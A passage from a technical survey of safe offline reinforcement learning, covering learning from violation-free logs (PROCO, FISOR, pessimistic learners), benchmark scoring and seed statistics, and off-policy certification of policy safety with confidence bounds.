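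Their theorem explains the effect. A sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem in which every state-action pair outside the data distribution $\mu_D$ has a cost of 1. With high probability, its policy satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr[\text{the run has left the data by step } t]\ \le\ \delta+g(\delta)+o(1).$$

Here $\delta$ is a chosen tolerance, $g(\delta)$ is the most reward that a policy could gain by leaving the data to that extent, and the last term vanishes as the dataset grows without limit. If every state in the data is safe, a run can't violate a rule without leaving the data, so the bound also limits violations. It requires the following:

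- The data distribution covers only safe states.
- At least one policy can start where the runs start and remain forever on state-action pairs that the data covers.
- The recorded rewards, right or wrong, lie between −1 and 1, and the policy that earns the most of them without leaving the data has a finite concentrability coefficient.
- The gain $g(\delta)$ never exceeds some finite $K$ and shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does.
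- The algorithm does nearly as well as any covered policy under every reward function that agrees with the data, including functions that drop to $-(K/\delta+2)$ outside it.

Only the part of the theorem about reward needs the further condition that every policy that stays in the data also earns a high true reward.

Someone with correct cost labels can check that every recorded state is safe, but the second condition is harder to verify. It holds if some drivers braked at the obstacle, but not in the log where everyone who met an obstacle drove into it, because the deletion leaves no recorded action that keeps the car within the data. When states never repeat exactly, no one can tell from a finite log whether a policy that stays within the data exists.

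The discount also weakens the bound over long runs. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a right-hand side of 1%, a policy can leave the data in every run and still satisfy the bound, as long as it leaves after about step 460.

Li and colleagues removed every step with a cost from 16 Safety Gymnasium datasets and trained pessimistic algorithms on the rest. At a cost limit of 34.29 per run (equivalent to averaging normalised costs over limits of 20, 40 and 80), ATAC was safe on nine tasks and PSPI on six. The best specialised safe method for each task, trained on the full data with its costs, was safe on seven. The pessimistic algorithms did worst on the four Circle tasks, where ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. Training a pessimistic algorithm on safe data was therefore competitive with specialised methods, but it did not make every policy safe.

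### Seventeen tasks with the violations removed

A later experiment used a much stricter limit and had worse results. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, removed the unsafe data from 17 Safety Gymnasium datasets and trained several methods on the rest. They also tested three of those methods with their own remedy, PROCO, added. They aimed for zero violations but counted a policy as safe if its total cost was at most 10 per run. In the table, a reward of 0 matches the lowest-reward run in the dataset and 1 matches the highest.

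| Method | Average reward | Average normalised cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| CDT | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| CCAC | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

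(CAPS generates several candidate actions and picks one whose predicted cost fits the limit. CCAC uses a conservative cost critic.)

FISOR, which is designed to avoid every violation, had a higher cost than plain imitation on 14 of the 17 tasks. Its critic explains why. Without violations, every recorded step has $h=-1$, and the feasible Bellman operator then gives

$$(1-\gamma)(-1)+\gamma\max\{-1,-1\}=-1$$

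for every state and action in the log. FISOR therefore treats all of them as permanently safe and favours whichever actions earn the most reward. In LSPC, all predicted costs are zero, so the autoencoder simply clones the log, and LSPC searches that clone for high rewards.

This makes safe-but-infeasible states a problem with the data as well as with the critic. Xue and colleagues give the example of an operator who halts a robot whenever it is about to hit something. The final recorded states break no rule, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. The log contains no later step that could correct the critic's error.

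Imitation avoids errors from a misleading critic because it doesn't use one, but its own errors compound once the policy drifts away from the data. If the policy has a 0.2% chance of leaving familiar states at each step, it will leave them at least once in 86% of 1,000-step runs. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) also fits a policy to a safe-only dataset and acknowledges that this policy isn't strictly guaranteed to be safe when it runs. The method uses the fitted policy only to restrict the final policy it trains.

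### Runs or steps?

How much of the failure comes from infeasible states depends on whether Xue and colleagues deleted whole runs or single steps, which they don't say. They count unsafe data in transitions (single steps) and write that the filtered datasets preserve "diverse feasibility levels", which suggests that they deleted steps. But their closing remarks describe realistic datasets of this kind as containing only safe trajectories.

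If only the unsafe steps were deleted, the data still contains the reckless behaviour that led to each violation. The experiment then shows that deleting violations doesn't remove the behaviour that causes them, but not that learning from entirely safe runs is dangerous.

If whole runs were deleted, few infeasible states could remain, because in a deterministic simulator a state followed by 500 safe steps can't be one from which a crash is unavoidable within 500 steps. Any remaining infeasible states would have to be shortly before the end of a recording, and most of the failure would have to come from imitation errors and the search for reward. The explanation that infeasible states in the data cause the failure therefore fits better if individual steps were deleted.

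### Writing the missing costs

PROCO replaces the deleted evidence with knowledge of the rule. It has three parts:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the safety rule, and writes a short program that labels a state as safe or unsafe. Its instructions are to be cautious and to label near-violations as unsafe too.
2. Seven neural networks learn from the safe log to predict the next state, and PROCO keeps the best five.
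3. Starting from recorded states, PROCO simulates the current policy's actions with some added noise. If any of the five networks predicts a next state that the program labels as unsafe, PROCO keeps the simulated step as a violation.

The safety critic trains on the simulated violations and the log, which the program relabels. The reward critic and the policy still train only on recorded steps.

PROCO tests each program on 100 real unsafe samples and on the safe log. The program should catch all the unsafe samples and label 10% to 30% of the safe log as unsafe. If it fails either test, the language model revises it, up to ten times. In one task, a robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards. The first program labelled 2% of the safe log as unsafe. The second extended the danger zone to 0.6 metres and labelled 40%, so the model settled on 0.45 metres. In a walking task with a speed limit,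 a program with a 5% margin missed two of the unsafe samples and one with a 10% margin missed one, so the model widened the margin to 15%. The programs missed these samples because the robot's observation gives its speed at the end of a step, which can differ from its speed during the step.

These checks use information that the other methods in the table didn't have, so PROCO isn't strictly a safe-only method. If a program caught all 100 samples in a single test, we could be fairly confident that it misses no more than about 3% of similar violations. But PROCO revises the program against the same 100 samples, which makes the result less convincing. The 10% to 30% range is a setting, not an estimate of how much of the log is dangerous, so the program has to label at least a tenth of even the most careful log as unsafe.

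Xue and colleagues measured the contribution of each part by removing it from the version that uses FISOR:

| Version | Average reward | Average normalised cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR alone | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| Cautious program, no simulation | 0.19 | 1.27 | 7 of 17 |
| Simulation, safe log not relabelled | 0.17 | 1.01 | 9 of 17 |
| No instruction to be cautious | 0.17 | 1.51 | 10 of 17 |
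| No checks or revisions | 0.15 | 1.45 | 8 of 17 |
| Full PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

Relabelling the log with the cautious program, without simulation, accounts for most of the fall in average cost. Simulation matters more for the number of safe tasks, which it raises from seven to 15. The simulation looks only one step ahead. With two steps, the average cost rose to 0.87, and with five to 4.41, because the predictions for the wheeled robots became unreliable. The benefit also depends on how the learner uses the new data. With PROCO's simulated violations, CPQ's average cost fell from 17.58 to 4.33 and BCQ-Lag's from 8.66 to 3.08, both still far above the limit.

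On five of the 15 safe tasks, safety came with a reward of 0.03 or lower, about as low as the worst recorded run. Some individual policies were also unsafe. On CarPush1, the mean cost was 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.86 over three policies, so at least one of them must have exceeded the limit. By the same calculation, at least one policy was unsafe on three more of the 15 tasks.

The missing knowledge can also come from a person. Xue and colleagues note that an expert could write the program instead of a language model. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) combines a dataset with outside knowledge of which states are unsafe to block actions that can't be shown to be safe. Its guarantee holds with high probability. Burnwal and colleagues instead keep a few known unsafe runs as negative examples. They argue that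 such runs often arise naturally, but the method works only if somebody has already recorded the relevant failures.

### Three theorems about estimated danger

Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO's critic recognises every infeasible state if three conditions hold. First, every sequence of actions from an infeasible state must reach a violation within some fixed number of steps, $H$. Second, for every state and action, the set of predicted next states must include the true one. Third, the discount must be close enough to 1. With FISOR's values of −1 and 25 and $\gamma=0.99$, $H$ can be at most 324.

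They concede that the predictions are rarely exact in practice. The theorem also guards only against labelling infeasible states as feasible, so a critic that labelled every state infeasible would satisfy it. It does not cover mistakes in the language model's program.

A second theorem allows for prediction errors. For an infeasible state,

$$Q_h(s,a)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma^{t})\,h_{\min}+\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb E[h(s_t)]-\gamma^{t}\,t\,L\,\eta,$$

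where $h_{\min}$ is the value of a safe state, $t$ is the step at which the expected violation is greatest, $\eta$ bounds the model's error per step, and $L$ measures how strongly such errors affect the expected violation. The critic recognises the danger if the right-hand side is positive. With FISOR's values, $L$ is 26. For a certain violation 10 steps ahead, $\eta$ must be below about 0.096, and for one 100 steps ahead, below about 0.009. This is the argument for a cautious program, which makes violations appear to start earlier and so shortens $t$.

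The theorem defines $\eta$ as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the proof uses it as if it were a total variation distance. After the standard conversion, the thresholds fall to about 0.018 and 0.00016. If the real motion is deterministic and the networks predict a spread of outcomes, the divergence is infinite and the bound doesn't apply.

The third theorem makes no assumption about the model's accuracy. It states that for every recorded state, adding PROCO to a method gives

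$$V_{\text{new}}(s)\ge V_{\text{old}}(s)\quad\text{or}\quad V_{\text{new}}(s)>0 .$$

The inequality means that the estimated danger doesn't fall, or that the critic still classifies the state as infeasible. But when the data contains no violations, $V_{\text{old}}$ is −1 everywhere, the lowest possible value, so any estimate would satisfy the inequality, even one from a critic that had learned nothing.

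When the log does contain violations, the proof has a gap, because it treats the learned value as a quantile and PROCO uses an expectile. Replacing one positive number above a quantile with another leaves the quantile unchanged, but the same replacement changes an expectile. Suppose half the actions in a state have a value of −1 and half have 25. FISOR's expectile is then 1.6, so the state counts as infeasible. If the 25s become 0.1s, which are still positive, the expectile falls to −0.89 and the state counts as feasible.

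Even a flawless version would apply to the critic's estimates rather than the policy's behaviour. Suppose the critic first assigns −1 to both braking and continuing, and the policy mostly brakes, as the recorded drivers did. PROCO's networks then wrongly predict that braking ends in a collision, and the critic's value for braking rises to 10. No estimate has fallen, but the policy is now more likely to continue than to brake.

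Xue and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a policy trained with PROCO won't be less safe than one trained without it, but their results include exceptions. On the Walker2d task, adding PROCO raised LSPC's normalised cost from 0.00 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83. On the hopper task, it raised LSPC's cost from 2.19 to 5.86.

### Putting unsafe data back

Xue and colleagues tested how much the deleted data mattered by returning 10%, 20%, 50% or all of the deleted unsafe data and training FISOR with and without PROCO. If a log originally had equal numbers of safe and unsafe steps, returning 10% of the unsafe ones would make about 9% of the new log unsafe.

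They repeated the 10% test with three random selections:

| Unsafe data returned | FISOR: reward, cost | FISOR with PROCO: reward, cost | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 10.70 | 0.14, 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| 10% | 0.43 to 0.46, 6.75 to 7.05 | 0.13 to 0.14, 0.73 to 0.76 | 11 of 17 each time |

The same unsafe data therefore helped FISOR and harmed PROCO. It gave FISOR's critic its first examples of danger and cut the average cost by about a third, though FISOR was still safe on only one or two tasks. PROCO had less to gain because it already had simulated violations. Xue and colleagues suggest that PROCO's cost rose because its policy also imitates the unsafe steps that were put back.

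As more of the unsafe data was added back, PROCO's cost rose moderately while its reward hardly changed. PROCO remained much safer than FISOR alone until all the unsafe data was back, when PROCO had lower costs but FISOR alone had higher rewards.

### Why the two results differ

The survival-instinct theorem predicts that safe-only data can be enough, but nearly every method in the PROCO experiment failed. The theorem applies to learners that assign worst-case values to anything missing from the data. From an infeasible state, every policy eventually reaches a violation and so leaves the safe data. A sufficiently pessimistic learner would therefore avoid such states without cost labels.

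FISOR, LSPC and CAPS don't have that kind of pessimism because they build on implicit Q-learning, which doesn't penalize states where the recorded data stops. Li and colleagues found that implicit Q-learning often kept robots upright for no longer than the recorded behaviour did. On a hopper dataset whose runs averaged 197 steps, it lasted 223 steps with a reward of zero everywhere, while PSPI lasted the maximum of 1,000. Xue and colleagues didn't test ATAC or PSPI.

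The different limits also make the results look further apart than they are. The experiments share 12 navigation tasks, and converting the normalised costs on those tasks to total cost per run gives:

| Method | Average cost per run on the 12 shared tasks |
|---|---|
| FISOR | 118 |
| LSPC | 44 |
| Imitation | 42 |
| PSPI | 37 |
| ATAC | 36 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 8 |

ATAC's lowest cost on any task was about 17 per run, so it would have exceeded the limit of 10 on every task. This may be partly because of how Li and colleagues chose its settings. They ran up to four versions in the simulator and, where any were safe, took the one with the highest reward, which favours policies that only just meet a limit of 34. With a limit of 10, they might have chosen more cautious settings. Either choice requires running the policies, which isn't possible with only a log.

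## What do tests on mixed-safety datasets establish?

Nearly all experimental results in this field come from training policies on a DSRL dataset, running them in the simulator that produced the data, and comparing their average cost with a limit. Whether a policy counts as safe depends heavily on the limit, the number of runs, and how the researchers chose their settings.

### The scoring rule

Later tests follow the procedure used by Liu and colleagues. They train each method with three random seeds and run each of the three resulting policies for 20 episodes. They calculate the normalised cost at three cost limits (10, 20 and 40 in Bullet Safety Gym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium) and average the results. A method counts as safe on a task if this average is at most 1.

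Averaging over limits makes sense for a method that adapts to the limit. LSPC, the autoencoder method of Koirala and colleagues, doesn't use the limit, so the procedure compares the same behaviour with all three. With limits of 10, 20 and 40, a measured cost of $C_\pi$ per run gives a score of

$$\frac{C_\pi}{3}\Big(\frac1{10}+\frac1{20}+\frac1{40}\Big)\approx\frac{C_\pi}{17.1}.$$

A policy can therefore have a cost of 17 per run and count as safe, although one of the limits is 10. The table marks two of LSPC's published results as safe even though their costs exceed the strictest limit. Both come from LSPC-O, the reward-seeking version. It scored 0.60 on DroneCircle, which corresponds to a cost of about 10.3 per run against a limit of 10, and 0.62 on CarPush2, which corresponds to about 21.3 against a limit of 20.

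Later work often uses a single limit. Wang and Zhang use 10, as do Tayal and colleagues, while Keswani and colleagues use 10 in Safety Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. A Bullet Safety Gym policy with a cost of 8 per run would score 0.47 under the three-limit average, 0.8 at a limit of 10, and 1.6 at a limit of 5.

### Three tests of LSPC

In the tests by Koirala and colleagues, LSPC-O was below the limit on all 28 tasks. In November 2026, Wang and Zhang compared LSPC with MoViL and found LSPC above the limit on 8 of 17 tasks. It would be easy to conclude that one of the results is wrong, but the tests differ in several ways:

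- Koirala and colleagues averaged over three limits, and Wang and Zhang used only the strictest of them.
- When they describe their baselines, Wang and Zhang don't state whether they ran LSPC-O or the more cautious LSPC-S, or with which settings.
- Koirala and colleagues used a special cost filter in MetaDrive and a wider range of codes on most Bullet Safety Gym tasks. A rerun without these adjustments would test a different policy.
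- The two tests used separately trained policies, and neither table gives the spread between seeds.

Keswani and colleagues provide a third test, for which they used the official LSPC code and its published settings. All three tests include the same 17 tasks, so their scores can be converted into cost per run:

| Test | Limit | LSPC tasks above the limit, as published | Average cost per run | Tasks costing more than 10 per run |
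|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koirala and colleagues | 10, 20 and 40, averaged | 0 of 17 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Wang and Zhang | 10 | 8 of 17 | 9.9 | 8 |
| Keswani and colleagues | 5 | 7 of 17 | 4.0 | 1 |

The results of the original test and the third one largely agree when expressed in the same units, although the task above 10 is DroneCircle in one and CarRun in the other. Their published verdicts differ mainly because the tests used different limits. That difference doesn't explain Wang and Zhang's result, because only one task in the original test would still have exceeded a limit of 10.

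Chance differences between seeds are also an unlikely explanation. On the nine MetaDrive tasks, LSPC's average cost per run was 5.0 in the original test, 6.1 in the third, and 10.9 in Wang and Zhang's. The spreads that Keswani and colleagues report imply a standard error of about 0.9 for a nine-task average. If seeds varied as much in the other tests, chance could explain the difference between 5.0 and 6.1, but probably not why 10.9 is so much higher than both.

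That leaves the version, the settings and the code. The results for AntRun suggest that the tests ran very different policies under the same name. LSPC had a reward of 0.44 and a cost of 7.7 in the original test, 0.94 and 14.6 in the second, and 0.15 and zero in the third. The ant ran fast in the second test and barely moved in the third. The evidence doesn't show which setting was responsible, but it does show that any claim that LSPC is safe on this benchmark applies only to a particular implementation.

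One comparison holds up in all three tests. LSPC earned more reward than FISOR and had a higher cost, on average in every simulator that each test covered. This is the sort of conclusion that the benchmark supports best, because a change of limit moves both methods' scores together. (The agreement is weaker than three independent replications, since Koirala and colleagues took FISOR's results from its original publication.)

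### Settings chosen in the simulator

Researchers often choose settings by comparing policies in the simulator, which someone with only logged data can't do. Koirala and colleagues widened LSPC's range of codes in Bullet Safety Gym "to enhance performance against baselines", since its costs there were low enough to allow it. Tayal and colleagues compared expectile settings for EpiFlow by running the policies in a boat simulator, and chose 0.9 because it gave the highest share of safe runs. Keswani and colleagues chose 16 candidate actions after trying 1, 4, 16 and 64 on five of their benchmark tasks.

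Choosing this way can make a policy look better than it is. Suppose five settings all produce policies with a true average cost of 11, the limit is 10, and each measured average has a standard error of 2. At least one of the five will look safe 84% of the time. Rerunning the chosen policy would show that its score was lucky, but it wouldn't help a user who has no simulator for choosing a setting.

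The damage is smaller when researchers use the same settings for every task, as Keswani and colleagues do, because they can't tune the settings to each task. In a cleaner test, researchers would choose the settings on one group of tasks and report results only for another. To match the real offline problem, they would have to choose the settings from the logged data alone.

### Clean runs and the violation rate

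Suppose a policy completes all its test runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the rate:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

| Clean runs, with no violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
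| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A policy that crashes on one run in eight could therefore still produce twenty clean runs. Showing that the crash rate is below 1% takes 299 clean runs, about 15 times the usual number of test runs per policy.

Some runs may include violations even when the published cost is 0.00. When costs are divided by a limit of 10, any average below 0.05 per run rounds to 0.00. A set of 60 runs could therefore include two violating steps if each costs 1.

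Average cost is also hard to estimate when the danger is rare. Suppose a robot gets stuck in a hazard in 2% of its runs, with a cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps, and incurs no cost in the rest. Its average cost is 20, twice a limit of 10. Yet it has a 67% chance of showing zero cost over 20 test runs, and a 30% chance over 60.

Tayal and colleagues ran each policy 500 times, which bounds the violation rate at 0.6% if no violations occur. This bound is an improvement, but it applies only to starting states drawn in the same way and to the simulator's physics.

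### Three seeds are three policies

The usual test runs three policies 20 times each. A user would deploy only one of them, so the relevant bound is the 14% given by that policy's 20 runs, not the 5% given by pooling all 60.

Pooled runs are evidence about the training method, but weaker evidence than 60 independent samples would be. If half of all seeds produce a perfect policy and the other half produce one that always crashes, three seeds will all be good one time in eight, and the test will then show 60 clean runs for a method that fails half the time. The sample size for estimating how often the method produces an unsafe policy is three, the number of seeds. Even if all three policies were known to be safe, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe policies would be 63%. With five seeds, it would be 45%.

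Getting that bound below 5% requires 59 safe policies. Keswani and colleagues report three hours of training per seed, so training 59 policies would take about 177 hours for a single task, which is probably why nobody does it.

As FOCAL's result on CarGoal2 showed, the spread between seeds can reveal an unsafe policy even when the average normalised cost is below the limit of 1. In the tests by Keswani and colleagues, LSPC's normalised cost on the hopper task averaged 0.45 across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Three values between 0 and 1 can't have a sample standard deviation above 0.58, so at least one policy exceeded the limit. The figures fit two policies with zero cost and one with a cost of about 1.35.

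If three policies are all within the limit of 1 and their mean $m$ is at least two thirds, their standard deviation is at most $\sqrt3\,(1-m)$. FOCAL's three policies had a mean of 0.91 on CarButton2, which gives a maximum of 0.16. Their standard deviation was 0.41, so at least one of them was over the limit.

Applying this reasoning to their whole table shows that on at least five of the 15 tasks where LSPC's average was within the limit, one or more of its policies exceeded it. FOCAL's average was within the limit on all 26 tasks, but one or more of its policies exceeded it on at least five. The true counts may be higher, because a small spread doesn't prove that every policy was safe. The tables by Koirala and colleagues and by Wang and Zhang can't be checked this way because they give no spreads.

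### Failures, rankings and other conditions

It is much easier for these tests to show that a policy is unsafe than to show that it is safe. CPQ's normalised cost of 12.51 on CarButton2 is strong evidence against that implementation on that task, and no amount of extra testing is likely to change that. If the rule permits no violations, a single run with a violation is enough to show that a policy fails it. Large differences between methods are also informative if the researchers used the same limit and gave each method similar care.

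Safety under other conditions has to be tested separately. Koirala and colleagues trained LSPC on MetaDrive's easiest roads with sparse traffic, and separately on its hardest roads with dense traffic, then ran both policies on the other combinations of road and traffic without retraining. Both stayed within all three cost limits, although the policy trained on easy roads earned less reward in the new settings. This is encouraging, but each setting had only 20 runs, and all used the same simulated car, so the result is little evidence of how the policies would handle worn brakes or a faulty sensor.

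Changing the mix of safe and unsafe runs can also change the result. Liu and colleagues made the data more tempting by removing the higher-reward runs from the low-cost half, and costs in Bullet Safety Gym usually rose. Yao and colleagues later found the same problem on their tempting datasets. Liu and colleagues also relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost runs as having low costs and high rewards. CPQ's cost then rose sharply in Safety Gymnasium, while its reward fell.

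Keswani and colleagues trained on only the 20% of runs with the lowest costs in each of three speed-limit tasks. FOCAL's measured cost stayed at zero on all three. Its reward hardly changed for the half-cheetah but fell from 0.83 to 0.27 for the hopper. They couldn't train on violation-free runs alone, because fewer than 3% of the runs in these datasets have zero cost.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the share of unsafe data. Removing the high-cost runs also makes the dataset smaller and changes which states it covers, and either change could alter the policy. Dataset size alone can matter. FOCAL's normalised cost on DroneCircle was zero with the full dataset and 0.53 with a random quarter of the runs.

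### Tests that would tell us more

Two series of datasets could separate the effect of unsafe data from the effect of having too little safe data. The first would pair the same 200 safe runs with 200, 800 and 3,800 unsafe ones, for unsafe shares of 50%, 80% and 95%. The second would use the same shares but hold the total at 1,000 runs, leaving 500, 200 and 50 safe runs. If costs rise in the first series, the added unsafe data is harmful. If they rise only in the second, the shortage of safe data is the more likely cause. Each step would need several random selections, since 50 safe runs could easily miss an important hazard. Xue and colleagues came closest to the first series when they put deleted unsafe data back into a safe log.

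Researchers should also report more than the average cost. In the boat experiment by Tayal and colleagues, the average cost at an expectile setting of 0.5 was 1.95 per run, which would be about a fifth of a limit of 10. But only 88.9% of the runs were safe. The rest hit an obstacle, at an average cost of nearly 18. Results tables could easily include the share of runs with any violation, the share above the limit and the cost of the worst run.

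Another useful figure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs, for example the worst 5%. Tayal and colleagues suggest it as a future training objective because it accounts for how severe the violations are. It would also work as a test score, but not with 20 runs, because the worst 5% would be a single run. With 500 runs, it would be an average over 25.

On problems small enough to solve numerically, researchers can compare the policy's behaviour with the true feasible set, as Wang and Zhang did for the learned sets in their Dubins car test. The comparison separates crashes the policy caused from crashes no policy could have prevented. If 3% of the starting states are infeasible, even a perfect policy crashes in 3% of runs.

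Knowing the feasible set also allows testers to start runs near its boundary, where a small error is enough to cause a crash. Suppose only 2% of random starting states lie there. A test with 500 random starts then includes about ten of them. If all 500 runs are clean, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.6% overall, but still 26% for starts near the boundary. Starting all 500 runs near the boundary would lower the second bound to 0.6% if every run were clean.

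## Can a policy be certified from logs before it is deployed?

Someone who has only a log has to estimate a new policy's cost from runs that other drivers or programs made, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. A certificate goes further by giving a bound, such as "this policy's average cost is at most 10", using a method that produces a false bound with at most a small probability $\delta$.

### Reweighting other drivers' runs

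The standard estimator is importance sampling. It gives each logged run a weight, which is how many times more likely the new policy $\pi$ was to take that run's actions than the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$:

$$\hat J_c(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}C(\tau_i)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

Starting states and transitions have the same probabilities under both policies, so these probabilities cancel and the estimator needs no model of the world. The estimate's average over possible logs equals the true value if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that $\pi$ might take.

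A run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action, and the log contains that action half the time. A 20-step run that matches the new policy throughout then has a weight of $2^{20}$, or about one million, and every other run has a weight of zero. If the log contains the action 10% of the time, the matching run has a weight of $10^{20}$.

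The weights also show how large a log has to be. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy violates a rule in fewer than 1% of runs takes 299 clean runs. If every decision matches with the same probability, the matching runs are fair samples of what the new policy would do, so the log has to contain about 299 of them:

| Logged actions that match the new policy | Runs needed, 1 decision | Runs needed, 5 decisions | Runs needed, 20 decisions |
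|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 330 | 510 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 600 | 9,600 | 314 million |
| 10% | 3,000 | 30 million | $3\times10^{22}$ |

A DSRL dataset has about 2,000 runs on average, many of them with hundreds of steps.

Only decisions where the two policies differ change the weight, so the number of logged runs needed depends heavily on how often the logged drivers acted safely. If 10% of drivers brake at each obstacle and a run contains five obstacles, evaluating a policy that always brakes takes 30 million logged runs, while evaluating one that always continues takes about 510. A mostly unsafe log therefore provides much weaker evidence about safe policies than about dangerous ones.

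How the safe actions are distributed across runs matters as well as their share. Suppose one careful driver made 10% of the runs and braked at every obstacle, and the new policy copies that driver. The weight of a run is then at most 10, however long the run, because the mixture of drivers produces such runs at least a tenth as often as the new policy does. But this calculation requires knowing the mixture. An analyst who modelled the log as one driver with a 10% chance of braking at each obstacle would give the careful driver's 20-obstacle runs a weight of $10^{20}$.

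A program that picks advertisements can record the probability of each choice, but human drivers can't, so their probabilities have to be estimated from the log. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that using estimated probabilities often predicts a new policy's performance more accurately than using the true ones. However, better accuracy on average doesn't guarantee that a particular prediction is close, and the bounds below assume the true probabilities.

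When importance sampling is used to estimate cost, it can also make a policy look perfectly safe because the log contains no evidence about it. If no logged run matches the new policy, every weight is zero, and so is the estimated cost. This can be fixed by estimating a safety score instead, $G=1-C/C_{\max}$, where $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a run. Missing evidence then lowers the score and makes the policy look dangerous.

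### A bound with a stated confidence

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, turned importance sampling into a certificate. They scale each run's return to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by the run's weight, and cut off the result at a threshold $c$. Cutting off large values can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the new average is also a lower bound on the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the log, the policy's expected return is at least

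$$\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar Y$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the cut-off values. The runs must be independent, the behaviour policy's probabilities must be known, and $c$ must not depend on the runs in the formula, so the method chooses $c$ on a separate twentieth of the data. The bound remains valid if the log lacks some of the new policy's actions, because returns are never negative. For safety, this holds for the score $G$ but not for the raw cost.

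One test of the bound used 100,000 runs of a 20-step problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The largest possible weighted return was about $10^{9.4}$, and the largest observed one was 316. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the 95% lower bound was 0.154. A standard inequality that depends on the largest possible value gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1.

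Even the good bound is coarse for certifying safety. If a run has 1,000 steps that can each incur a cost of 1, a cost limit of 10 corresponds to a score of 0.99. The hill problem's gap of 0.037 between average and bound would then be 37 units of cost, nearly four times the limit.

In a simulator trained on data from a large company's website, the same method needed 2 million runs of 20 steps each to show with 95% confidence that a new advertising policy was better than the old one. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so collecting that much data was practical. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) points out that the method needs too much data for robotics.

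### The least data that any certificate needs

A better estimator might seem to be the answer, but Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, proves a limit that applies to all of them. The task is to certify that a new policy has a higher expected return than the one that made the log, whose action probabilities are known. Any procedure with an error probability of at most $\delta$ needs, on average, at least

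$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{K^*}$$

logged runs. To define $K^*$, consider every possible world in which the new policy is no better than the old one. $K^*$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution of logged runs and the closest distribution that such a world could produce. If $K^*=0.001$ and $\delta=5\%$, the minimum is about 3,000 runs. If $K^*=0$, no amount of data is enough.

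Whether a policy can be certified from a log depends on which actions the log covers. If the new policy would take an action that the log lacks, it can be certified only if it would still be safer than the logged behavior when that action is assumed to have the worst possible outcome. In the log where everyone who met an obstacle drove into it, braking is in fact safer, but no procedure can certify this from the log because braking has to be treated as a crash.

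$K^*$ is also at most proportional to the share of logged runs that the new policy could have produced, so exponential growth with the number of differing decisions sometimes comes from the log rather than the estimator. But existing methods do waste data. If 10% of drivers brake at a single decision and braking never fails, counting the runs in which the driver braked certifies a failure rate below 1% from about 3,000 logged runs. The 2015 bound needs about 680,000 because it treats chance variation in the number of braking drivers as uncertainty about the result. Wang's method removes this noise by using the known action probabilities, and it came within a factor of 1.7 of the minimum in experiments with up to a few decisions. Certificates similar to the 2015 bound needed 9 to 52 times as many runs as Wang's, or failed. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) finds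 a related penalty for rare failures when a method discards the record of which action preceded each failure.

Extra assumptions can reduce the data needed for certification, but they can also raise the risk of a wrong certification if they are false. Wang calculates by how much. Suppose an assumption lets the procedure certify a policy with a tenth of the data at $\delta=5\%$. If the assumption is false, the probability of certifying a policy that is no improvement is, in the worst case, about $0.05^{1/10}$, or 74%.

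### Algorithms that can refuse

A certificate for one policy isn't enough when a program has searched through thousands, because the policy with the best estimate is often the one whose estimate is most inflated by chance. A bound calculated on the same data has the same bias. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) introduced *Seldonian algorithms*, which deal with this by splitting the log. The algorithm uses one part to choose a single candidate policy and the other to test whether that policy is safe. If the test fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

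The promise is

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

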